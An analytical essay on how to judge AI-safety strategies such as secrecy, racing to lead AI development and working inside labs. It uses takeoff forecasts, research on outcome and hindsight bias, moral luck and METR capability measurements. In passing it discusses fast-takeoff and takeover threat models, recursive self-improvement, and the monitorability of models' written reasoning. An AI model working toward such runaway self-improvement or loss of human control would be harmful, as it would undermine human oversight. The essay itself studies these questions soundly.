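# Why AI strategy bets like secrecy and insider positioning are hard to score in hindsight

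## The three strategies and what it means to judge them

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. It grew out of a small circle of researchers, writers and donors who argued, from the 2000s on, that an AI system far more capable than people might pursue goals nobody intended and kill or disempower humanity. For more than a decade, people who share that worry have had to decide what to do about a technology they mostly did not control. Much of the argument over how well they chose concerns three strategies: secrecy, racing to lead AI development, and working inside AI companies.

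### Secrecy, racing and insider positioning

Secrecy means withholding research, models, capabilities or plans from outsiders, for safety or other reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit and one of the field's oldest organisations, made its research private by default because it feared helping others build more powerful systems. OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

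Racing means developing advanced AI quickly in the belief that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that, as he understands it, Dario Amodei led the scaling-up of the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI partly to increase the company's lead over China. Amodei is now the chief executive of Anthropic.

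Insider positioning means seeking influence over AI developers through jobs, board seats, grants or investment. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Ben Landau-Taylor, 2025) recounts that in 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's leader, Holden Karnofsky, received a seat on OpenAI's board.

People often combine these strategies. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective by a member of the safety community, describes "the plan" as its author understood it in mid-2024. Part of the plan was to invest heavily in Anthropic in order to do technical research there, pioneer voluntary safety commitments and buy a "seat at the table". Racing was a fallback, which the author calls distant and less preferred. The idea was to build a lead of many months and spend those months on safety. One reader objected that this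 was the plan of the people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that others in the field had been trying to keep other plans alive.

### Why a fast takeoff favours all three

Many of these bets relied on a forecast of a fast takeoff, a rise from modest to overwhelming AI capability that is too quick or too sudden for the world to adjust. The usual mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research help to build better systems, which do the research faster still. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) describes a "hard takeoff" as one in which this process takes AI from automated research to superintelligence within months, days or even hours. Four of the experts interviewed for it thought a hard takeoff likely and one thought it unlikely. One interviewee, David Krueger, found it highly plausible that less than a month would separate a recognisable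 status quo from superhuman systems running out of control, while another, Ajeya Cotra, expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

An example with invented numbers shows why the speed of AI progress matters so much to racing. Suppose measured capability doubles every year. A developer three months ahead of its rival then has a system about 1.2 times as capable, which gives it little more than a commercial advantage. If capability doubles every week instead, the same lead is thirteen doublings, and the system is about 8,000 times as capable. A developer with that lead might be able to stop everyone else, so it seems extremely important that this developer be careful.

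A fast takeoff also strengthens the case for secrecy. If one missing idea separates a modest system from an overwhelming one, publishing it may give the overwhelming system to whoever acts first, leaving nobody time to prepare a defence. The case for insider positioning gets stronger too, because legislatures take months or years to pass a law. In a takeoff that lasts weeks, the few people already in positions of influence at the leading developer would make the decisions, and a board seat obtained years earlier could matter more than any campaign started afterwards.

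A gradual takeoff weakens all of these arguments but doesn't refute them. Rivals catch up, regulators have time to act, and outside researchers can study early systems and learn from their failures if someone gives them access.

### Prudence, effect and forecast

People arguing about the strategies tend to mix up three questions. Was the decision prudent, meaning good given what its makers knew or could reasonably have found out at the time? Did it do good? Was the forecast behind it right?

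A laboratory might discover a new training method and keep it secret for a year because its staff expect AI to leap ahead within that year and don't want a careless group to have the method when it does. Whether they were prudent depends on whether they weighed the evidence and the drawbacks of waiting or acted on a rumour. Their forecast is right if the leap comes within the year. Whether the delay did good depends on who went without the method, which may have been a gang of fraudsters or outside researchers who would have used it to find a dangerous flaw.

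These three facts can vary independently, so there are eight possible cases, and none of them is absurd. The staff can act on a rumour of a leap that never comes and still spare the public a year of fraud. They can also weigh everything carefully, predict the leap correctly, and leave the world worse off because nobody found the flaw in time.

Anyone who says the delay did good is comparing what happened with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a different decision. An averted harm is one that would have occurred without the precaution but did not occur with it. In the example, the averted harms are the frauds that nobody committed. An investigator can check that these frauds did not occur, but has to infer that they would have occurred without the delay.

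The forecast is easier to check than the other two questions, but checking it doesn't answer them. Ngo writes that events have vindicated Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argued for a much slower takeoff than Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, originally predicted. If he is right, that counts against Yudkowsky's early forecast. But it could still have been reasonable for someone in 2015, with no capable language models to examine, to prepare for a fast takeoff, since people sensibly insure against events they think unlikely. The forecasting dispute also isn't over. Ngo notes that several prominent safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously an imminent "software-only singularity", in which AI-driven research produces explosive progress without more hardware, though Ngo doesn't expect one.

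### What people in the field called mistakes

McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each whether the AI safety community had made, or was making, any big mistakes. He found no consensus, and their emphasis varied a great deal. If the strategies were easy to score, we might expect the people closest to them to agree.

| Mistake | Respondents who raised it | Disagreement among the respondents |
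|---|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 | Adam Gleave, who shared the criticism, warned against swinging too far the other way |
| Being too insular | 8 | Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 | Four found some voices too extreme or weird; Krueger found the field too timid |
| Helping to bring OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind into being | 5 | Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might be positive overall |
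| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 | None reported |
| Being too close to the AI companies | 3 | Daniel Filan, though concerned, saw a need to balance inside and outside pressure |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 | One respondent favoured a pause |
| Neglecting the public and government policy | 3 | Two respondents, asked what would help, were unenthusiastic about regulation |

The counts are minimums. Not every topic came up in every interview, so "5 respondents" means that at least five held the view and thought it important enough to mention, and the other twelve did not necessarily disagree. The sample also has a gap relevant to this subject, because nobody McLean approached at MIRI was available, and many of the respondents criticised MIRI.

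All three strategies drew criticism. Cotra thought that some safety researchers, including those at MIRI, had been too secretive. She also saw secrecy as a sign that work may be poor, since secret work gets little feedback from people with other perspectives and researchers are tempted to share impressive results. On racing, Filan asked what one would conclude if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Bernardi in effect answered that OpenAI, by releasing its models widely, had given the world experience with AI and prompted policymakers to take an interest. Elmore condemned the hope of solving the problem through back-room deals and powerful positions in the right companies.

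Some of these disagreements arise partly because people were answering different questions. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that the purely theoretical projects of the past had not worked very well. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's early theory, saying that there were then no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. They could both be right, since Garriga-Alonso was judging the results and Hubinger was judging whether the choice was reasonable at the time. The disagreement over whether the AI companies should exist is harder to resolve, because both sides are making claims about effects and neither can observe a world without OpenAI for comparison.

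### Two critics and a defender

Landau-Taylor, an analyst of industrial economics who writes from outside the field, thinks the verdict is clear. He argues that safety advocates inspired ambitious people to build superintelligent AI by telling them it was achievable and supremely powerful. His evidence is mostly a series of introductions. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by the institute that later became MIRI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference and helped found OpenAI months later. From 2015 to 2022, leaders of the movement openly helped the AI companies recruit.

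He also says that nobody can claim to have been surprised. In 2013 he asked two leading figures, one of them the head of MIRI, why raising awareness would help when it might push people to speed up the very research they feared. Both already knew the argument and called that outcome entirely plausible, but neither gave a reason to think the benefits would be greater. This is the right kind of evidence for judging prudence because the warning came before the result, although it rests on one man's memory of private conversations. He admits that he got the details wrong, because he had imagined a sprint against foreign projects and the race turned out to be commercial competition among American companies.

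His claim that the advocates sped AI up is weaker than it looks. The introductions show that these people were present, but not how soon DeepMind, OpenAI or similar companies would have appeared without them. His complaint is also in tension with Cotra's, since she thought MIRI published too little, while he objects that the movement talked about the power of AI at all.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* agreed that safety leaders had made poor decisions, such as the botched attempt to remove Sam Altman as head of OpenAI in 2023, but defended slowing AI down. The reader argued that if AI is dangerous, damaging but survivable warning signs will probably come first, and slower development leaves more time to respond to them. This argument relies on a gradual takeoff, because in a fast one the warnings might come too late to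 use.

Ngo (2024) made a different objection while he was still working at OpenAI. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he called the safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions which significantly increase its power. His examples cover both insider positioning and secrecy. They include gaining influence within corporations and governments, favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants, and trying to prevent the release of research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). He did not call these actions selfish, or even misguided, and he granted that nobody gets anything done without some of them. He argued that outsiders resist them whatever the motive, because they cannot easily tell a sincere motive from a self-interested one when both lead to the same behaviour. As examples of this resistance,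 he cited public criticism of unreleased models and of billionaire philanthropy, and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI. He proposed doing work that the public can see to be legitimate, and giving more weight to whether decision-makers are competent than to whether they already worry about AI.

This means the strategies have a downside that does not depend on anyone's intentions. How much harm they did still depends on what would have happened without them. One later reader of Ngo's 2024 post accepted its facts but thought AI safety would have become a polarised issue in the United States whatever the community did.

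By 2026 Ngo had become harsher. In *What just happened?* he argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic under the banner of safety. He declines to say that the acceleration was bad for the world, because he does not trust himself to reason on that scale. He says instead that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power. He also praises MIRI for keeping its research private, as an example of people giving up prestige for principle. Two years earlier he had listed withholding information among the ways of gaining power, and an observer who sees only the withholding cannot tell whether it is a principled sacrifice or a way to gain power.

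The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems whose output is hard for people to check, replied to Ngo. He granted that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable and so had sped up investment. He said that if the policy he and others followed had made things worse, he ought to change what he works on. But he thought Ngo had assumed, without showing it, that the benefits were close to zero, and he described ways the situation could be worse. In his view, current systems could do far more damage than they do, but mostly don't. They write out a rough account of their reasoning, which people can monitor. They are also of some use on tasks with no automatic check, including research on their own safety.

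Ngo answered that a careful accounting would need counterfactuals that he does not think anyone can reliably evaluate, and that most of the good news was luck. Both men have spent years inside the companies they are judging, and they accept many of the same facts about what those companies did. They disagree about what the world would look like if safety researchers had stayed away.

The same person can even see both good and bad results from one bet. *Have we already lost?* lists the community's concentration on Anthropic among the things that have gone worse since 2024, but also counts Anthropic's better chance of taking and keeping the lead as a reason for hope.

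Four problems make these disputes hard to settle. Luck affects outcomes, so a good or bad result can mislead people about the decision behind it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way, so every estimate of its effect depends on a guess about what other people would have done. The harms that a precaution averted leave no trace, while its drawbacks are often visible. The reasons people give for a strategy also shift over the years, which makes it hard to say what the strategy was supposed to achieve.

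## The difference between a prudent decision and a good result

Knowing how a decision turned out makes it hard to judge whether it was prudent. Psychologists have studied two errors people make when they try. Outcome bias is rating the quality of a decision by its result, even when the result gives no new information about the decision. Hindsight bias is overestimating, after learning the result, how foreseeable it was.

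Suppose a laboratory publishes a training method after fairly estimating a 5% chance of serious misuse, and the misuse happens. Critics show hindsight bias if they say that anyone could have seen it coming, and outcome bias if they accept the 5% estimate but still think worse of the decision because of the misuse.

### What the experiments found

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, explained that to demonstrate outcome bias, an experimenter must tell the judge everything relevant that the decision-maker knew and then change only the result. If the decision-maker knew things the judge doesn't, the judge may reasonably treat a bad result as evidence of what those things were.

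In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate, and the operation succeeds in one version while the man dies in another. The students were reminded to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision, then rated it from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The physician's decision averaged 0.85 after a success and −0.05 after a death. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points, even though many students remembered their earlier answer to the same case and repeated it.

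Readers of a medical story may suspect that the physician knew more than the story includes, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the certain $200, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid off. In both medicine and AI strategy, people rarely learn what the rejected option would have brought.

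In the last experiment, which measured trust, students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. Each would get $20 if the classmate drew a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one condition, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching was sensible after a loss but a mistake after a win, because drawing a red card suggests that the deck has many of them. Yet students put more trust in the classmate who had made the worse choice. Among those who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. Among those who read that the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

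In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. Each participant read only one ending, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. This is also closer to ordinary life, where people see one result.

| Who decided to operate | Study | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
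|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The usual measure of such a gap is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. In the replication it was 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing these figures closely, because the designs differ. No group in the replication read the story without an ending, so the results can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

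Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in their first experiment whether results should count in judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still rated decisions higher when they succeeded. People in the 2023 study mostly thought the outcome should be taken into account, and averaged above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 said no, and even they showed the bias (d = 0.64).

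Some of this may be a disagreement about words. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) points out that "decision" can mean either the process of deciding or the whole event, including the result. People say ordering the fish was a good decision when it was delicious, and they aren't mistaken. The card experiment is harder to explain this way, because the students were saying whom they would trust with the next choice.

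### Whether one bias causes the other

Hindsight bias seems to explain little of outcome bias. People who hear of a bad result think worse of the decision, but apparently not mainly because they conclude that the result was foreseeable. About two weeks after the 2012 Olympics, Blank and colleagues asked 123 people in Britain and 159 in Germany how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable this had been, and how good the 2005 decision to choose London was. People who thought the Games a success also thought better of the decision (the correlations were 0.46 and 0.36). Foreseeability had a smaller effect of its own and explained almost none of the effect of success. The study is correlational, so a general fondness for London could explain part of the link. But Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues, in *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, found a similar pattern in experiments about an investment,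 a social worker's decision and a gun law. Judgments of likelihood explained little or none of the effect of the result.

Blame seems to work differently. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń report ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In one story, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. When the story ended with a flood that kills one worker and his two children, participants thought she had had less reason to expect a dry year, so they judged her more negligent and blamed her more. These changes in judgment accounted for nearly all of the outcome's effect on blame, but the punishment participants favoured still depended heavily on the outcome itself.

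The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference. "Was it a good decision?" encourages people to consider the result, while "Was she negligent?" directs them to what she should have expected. Both questions come up in arguments about AI strategy. Showing critics the odds at the time of the decision may answer the charge that a laboratory should have known better, but it won't necessarily persuade those who are reacting to the result.

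### Judging only by what people knew

The usual remedy is to judge a decision only by what its makers knew at the time. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, relies on the same idea when he distinguishes caution that was excessive ex ante (judged beforehand) from caution that proved unnecessary ex post (judged afterwards). This approach assumes that the judge can find out what the decision-makers knew, that their knowledge is the right standard, and that their account of the odds is honest.

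Someone judging a decision often can't find out what the decision-maker knew, and then the result is useful evidence. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* (2016) discusses an American case in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer said the driver had moved quickly, as if for a weapon, but the driver had none. A majority of the appeals court ruled that the jury shouldn't hear that he was unarmed, because the officer hadn't known it. The dissenting judges thought it would help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer, since an unarmed man is less likely to move as though he were drawing a gun.

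The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that learning that something happened is a reason to think the people involved had evidence for it, because evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it. He thinks this holds even for a judge who can see all the evidence they had. Suppose an analyst has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two formulas is correct for it. One gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of the disease, and the other gives 0.1%. If the person falls ill, the analyst should lean towards the first formula, and so towards the view that the data had pointed to cancer all along.

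Baron and Hershey can accept nearly all of this, because they define outcome bias as the influence a result still has on a judgment when it adds no information about the decision. Hedden grants that people can change their opinions more than the evidence warrants. The result should matter less as the judge learns from memos, test results and witnesses what the decision-makers knew, and for a bet on a fair roulette wheel it should not matter at all. How much one result should change a judge's opinion depends on how much more likely that result was after a bad decision than after a good one.

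The second assumption fails when ignorance is itself a fault. Kneer and Skoczeń use the standard American legal distinction between a reckless person, who is aware of a substantial risk, and a negligent person, who should have been aware of it. If we counted only actual knowledge, we would acquit a laboratory that avoided testing its model for fear of what it might find. So prudence also depends on what the decision-makers could reasonably have found out. A judge therefore has to assess their earlier decision about how hard to look, and can do that without knowing the result too. As Baron and Hershey note, a bad result makes people think of the argument for gathering more information, but that argument is equally good when things go well.

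Hindsight bias can also affect judgments about what someone "could reasonably have found out." Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for attendants over the winter as a precaution against flooding. Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of those who judged beforehand wanted the precaution, while 56.9% of those who judged as jurors after a flood said the city should have taken it. Special instructions meant to counter the bias did not help. Someone who says a laboratory ought to have investigated a danger should therefore be able to point to a reason that existed before the harm, such as a warning from a colleague or a similar failure elsewhere. They should also be willing to make the same complaint about a laboratory that skipped the investigation and was lucky.

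The third assumption is the most troublesome for AI strategy. If the people who made a bet also report the odds, they can justify nearly anything. A developer who raced can say that a reckless rival was 80% likely to get there first, and a researcher who kept a result secret can say that publication carried a 10% risk of catastrophe. Neither has to be lying, since memory and self-interest can lead them to the same figure. Baron and Hershey accept that judging by results makes more sense when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators.

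Someone else's estimate of the odds can reduce hindsight bias. When Kneer and Skoczeń added an expert witness who put the chance of a flood that year at 5%, participants gave similar probabilities whether or not the flood had happened. The difference in perceived negligence between the two outcomes was no longer statistically significant, and the difference in blame shrank by about half. The correction was incomplete, since more than half of the participants still gave a probability above 5%.

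AI strategy has no long record of past cases from which experts could estimate odds. The specialists McLean interviewed differed widely about how fast a takeoff would be, so someone judging a decision will usually get a range of odds from outsiders. But if the decision makes sense only at odds well outside that range, its makers' sincere belief in those odds isn't enough to make it prudent. They have to show what private information justified the odds, preferably in something they wrote before the result.

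### Moral luck

Some philosophers think that even a repaired version of the rule leaves something out. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, agrees that people can assess a choice by what its maker could have known, but says that another kind of assessment has to wait for the result, because the result determines what the person has done. He imagines someone who has left a bath running with a baby in it. As they race up the stairs, they already know that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned, and have merely been careless if it hasn't. Nagel thinks this verdict is a real moral judgment rather than a passing reaction, since anyone could state it in advance. He also discusses the Decembrists, Russian officers who persuaded their troops to revolt against the tsar in 1825. They would have been heroes had they won, but because they lost, they bore some responsibility for the terrible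 punishment of the men who followed them.

Bernard Williams's essay, also called *Moral Luck* and reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, describes a painter he calls Gauguin, who leaves people with strong claims on him to pursue his art. Nobody can know beforehand whether he will become a great painter, and Williams holds that only success can justify the choice. Williams challenges the rule more directly than Nagel does, because he asks whether the choice was rational as well as whether it was moral. He also distinguishes between kinds of failure. If an injury on the way to Tahiti ends Gauguin's career, the sacrifice was for nothing, but he never learns whether he was wrong. If he reaches Tahiti and paints badly, his failure shows that the project itself was mistaken.

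That distinction is useful for AI. A funder who gets a board seat to restrain a company may fail because the company goes bankrupt for unrelated reasons, or because the board turns out to have no real power over the chief executive. Only the second failure counts against the idea of insider positioning. But the comparison with Gauguin is imperfect, because a funder can assess more in advance. Williams scoffs at the idea that Gauguin might have consulted professors of art, whereas a funder can ask corporate lawyers how much power a board seat usually carries.

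Nagel admits that holding people responsible for luck looks irrational from another angle, and compares it to strict liability, which makes people legally liable without fault. Ordinary opinion also supports his view less firmly than he supposed. Kneer and Skoczeń asked participants to compare two farmers who had made the same choice, one of whom was unlucky. More than 60% blamed the two equally, although only 49% would have punished them equally.

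Nagel and Williams make a good case that results can change what people are answerable for. If a company tests a model carefully before releasing it and criminals then use it, the company may owe the victims help and compensation, but the release wasn't necessarily imprudent. There are also limits to what a good result can excuse. Nagel says that some acts are so risky that no result can make them right, and Williams says that even if Gauguin succeeds, the people he hurt don't have to accept his justification. Both points apply to racing, where a developer takes risks on behalf of people who never agreed to them.

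### A standard for prudence

Judging whether an AI decision was prudent requires looking at the information available, the alternatives considered, the odds a well-informed outsider would have given, and what would have been lost by waiting to learn more.

The best evidence of what people knew or could have learned comes from records, such as test reports, internal objections and published forecasts, that date from before the result.

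The alternatives matter because a decision can be better than doing nothing and still be imprudent. A laboratory worried about a model can publish it or keep it secret, but it can also show the model to a few outside researchers, release it in stages, or describe the results without the technical details. Someone who wants to influence AI developers can take a job with one, work for a regulator, or fund independent testing. If nobody considered an obvious option with fewer drawbacks, that counts against the decision even if the result was good.

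An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh the outsider's odds against the harm from waiting. A laboratory must decide whether to release a model now or withhold it for six months. Misuse would do 100 units of harm, withholding would prevent half of that, and the delay itself would do 2 units of harm. Withholding is worthwhile if the chance of misuse is above 4%. Half of the well-informed outsiders put that chance at 2% and half put it at 10%, and the staff have no reason to prefer either group. At the average of 6%, withholding prevents 3 units of expected harm and does 2, for a net gain of 1 unit.

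Now suppose a two-week test would reveal which group is right, at a loss of 0.1 units. If the answer is 10%, the staff withhold the model and gain 3 units. If it is 2%, they release it, gaining nothing but avoiding a pointless delay. The average gain is 1.5 units, 0.5 more than without the test. That improvement is five times the loss from running the test. Staff who skip it are imprudent whether they release the model or withhold it, and whether or not anyone misuses it.

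Expectations about takeoff affect this calculation mainly by changing how much a developer could lose by waiting. In a gradual takeoff, it loses little by testing for two weeks. Someone who expects AI to leap ahead within the month may think a careful developer could lose its lead in that time. Some choices are also easier to reverse than others. A laboratory that withholds a method can publish it later, but can't take it back once others have copied it, while a company may offer a board seat only once. People who defend a hasty decision by saying there was no time to learn more should therefore be able to show that informed people outside their own circle also thought time was short.

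## How much one outcome can show

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one view than under another. If the evidence is twice as probable under the first view, it should double the odds a person gives that view. Someone who thought the two views equally likely now favours the first by 2 to 1, and someone who was 3 to 1 against it is now 3 to 2 against it. They can agree on how strong the evidence is even though they still disagree about which view is more likely.

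### Counting harmless releases

Suppose defenders of caution put the chance that releasing a certain kind of model causes serious harm at 10%, and critics put it at 1%. A laboratory releases one and no serious harm follows. The critics gave that result a probability of 99% and the defenders gave it 90%, so it favours the critics by 1.1 to 1. An observer who initially gave the two views equal odds should now give the critics' view a probability of only 52%, because both sides expected a harmless release.

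When releases are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and it takes 32 harmless releases to reach 20 to 1 in the critics' favour. A single harmful release favours the defenders by 0.10/0.01, or 10 to 1, and it takes about 24 harmless ones to cancel it. The defenders' claim is hard to refute because it puts the chance of harm at only 10%. If they had put it at 50%, five harmless releases would be enough to reach 20 to 1.

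Real releases are rarely independent. Four versions of one model share most of their training and safeguards, so criminals who find the first version useless will probably find the others useless too. Models also become more capable, so the defenders might put the danger at only 2% for today's models and keep their larger estimate for later ones. A harmless release today would then be almost no evidence about their main worry.

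| What the 32 harmless releases were like | Odds in the critics' favour |
|---|---|
| Independent, with a 10% danger each on the defenders' view | 21 to 1 |
| Eight groups of four near-copies, each group safe or harmful as a whole | 2.1 to 1 |
| Independent, but with only a 2% danger each on the defenders' view | 1.4 to 1 |
| All near-copies of one model, safe or harmful together | 1.1 to 1 |

Defenders can abuse the point about capability by always claiming that the next model will be the dangerous one. To prevent this, they should say in advance which capabilities would make them expect harm from a model.

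People can sensibly change a policy long before they have settled the dispute behind it. Suppose a laboratory should withhold its model if the chance of misuse is above 4%. An observer who gives equal weight to estimates of 10% and 1% puts the chance at 5.5% and recommends withholding. After eight independent harmless releases of similar models, the observer lowers the figure to 3.9% and recommends releasing, although the odds against the 10% estimate are still only about 2 to 1. The earlier recommendation was not a mistake, because the observer did not yet have the evidence from those releases.

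### Learning from few cases

Most strategic bets on AI get far fewer than 32 trials. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations learn from few cases. They can learn more from each event by recording more of its details and getting more people to interpret it. They can also simulate experience by studying events that nearly happened or could have happened.

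After a harmless release, a laboratory can find out how many people tried to misuse the model, how far they got and what stopped them. Suppose the defenders' view implies a 60% chance that this search finds at least one near miss, and the critics' view implies a 10% chance. Finding none would favour the critics by 0.90/0.40, or 2.25 to 1, which is stronger evidence than eight harmless releases. Finding at least one would favour the defenders by 6 to 1. Near misses are more common than disasters, so people can learn from them sooner.

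Near misses are also open to conflicting interpretations. March and colleagues note that when two aircraft nearly collide, one person can see proof of danger and another proof that the safeguards work. An AI laboratory can limit this problem by writing down beforehand what it would count as a near miss and which view that would support.

Organisations also need their members to agree on what happened, and March and colleagues warn that their methods guarantee neither agreement nor valid knowledge. A group can agree without getting closer to the truth. Eight of the specialists McLean interviewed thought the AI safety community was too insular. If they are right, a lesson the whole community draws from an event may be one interpretation repeated many times.

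### Fast takeoff as an unfinished bet

A fast takeoff can happen only once. Suppose that in 2015 someone gave it a 20% chance of happening by 2040, while a sceptic gave it 2%. If it hasn't happened by 2040, the outcome favours the sceptic's forecast over the other by 0.98 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. Preparing for an event with a 20% chance can still be prudent, even though such events fail to happen four times out of five.

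It also isn't 2040 yet. If both people spread their probability evenly over the 25 years, the first eleven years without a takeoff favour the sceptic by less than 1.1 to 1, and the other person should lower their estimate from 20% to about 12%. That drop is too large for someone who expected the takeoff to begin only once AI systems could do most AI research by themselves.

Other predictions that often came with the forecast are more informative. One was that AI would have little practical use until shortly before the leap. Another was that a single missing insight might separate a weak system from an overwhelming one. Neither has held up well. AI systems became useful gradually, mostly as developers trained them with more computing power. This is strong evidence against a sudden leap from weak systems, but much weaker evidence against a feedback loop that starts when AI is already strong.

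In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to view the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, as "a discontinuous moment" when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. This changes the safety strategy. If AGI arrives in a single moment, developers can only practise for it by treating weak systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. But they can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching what happens if AGI arrives through a series.

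An author at MIRI objected in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the past trend, but a trend can be steep, and a predictable upheaval can still be unsafe. The author also found it odd to call progress continuous while predicting centuries of change within a few years. That slightly overstates OpenAI's prediction, which was that the transformation would start within a few years and eventually leave the world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. But the main objection is sound, because OpenAI's statement leaves open how quickly one system will follow another.

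Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that several jumps had already happened, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. He also warned that a safety method can abruptly stop working when models pass some level of ability. If so, the danger could change suddenly even if capability improves smoothly.

Eighteen months after OpenAI's statement, its chief scientist sounded much more worried about speed. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that forecasts of a fast takeoff usually rely on. He expected capability jumps over the next few years to be at least as large as the recent ones, and said he was concerned that nobody was prepared.

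The two statements are compatible, because a feedback loop can speed up a series of increasingly useful systems without any single leap. But Pachocki's forecast weakens the practical conclusion OpenAI drew in 2025, since a developer learns less from the current system if the next one comes sooner and differs from it more. The 2025 statement therefore didn't prove that preparing for a fast takeoff had been foolish.

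Neither statement is strong evidence about takeoff. A company that sells access to its models has a financial incentive to believe that releasing them is good for safety. Pachocki asked for slowdowns, which makes his essay harder to dismiss as advertising, but outsiders cannot check the internal results behind it.

### What the measurements imply

Outsiders can check more of the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. One of its measures is a model's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons were doubling about every 110 days, and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

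At that pace, a developer three months ahead of its rival has a model that can do tasks about 1.8 times as long. That lead is useful, but far smaller than the 8,000-fold advantage that three months would bring if capability doubled every week.

If the doubling time stays constant, even at a short interval, people can roughly predict what is coming. In a fast takeoff, we would expect it to keep shrinking, and it has shrunk somewhat. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but wrote that month that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. The November figure is shorter still, at roughly half the long-run average.

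The trend in METR's time horizons seems fairly solid, but the horizons themselves are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

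The same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed the 30-minute mark by early 2025, so this easy stretch can't explain their rapid progress since then.

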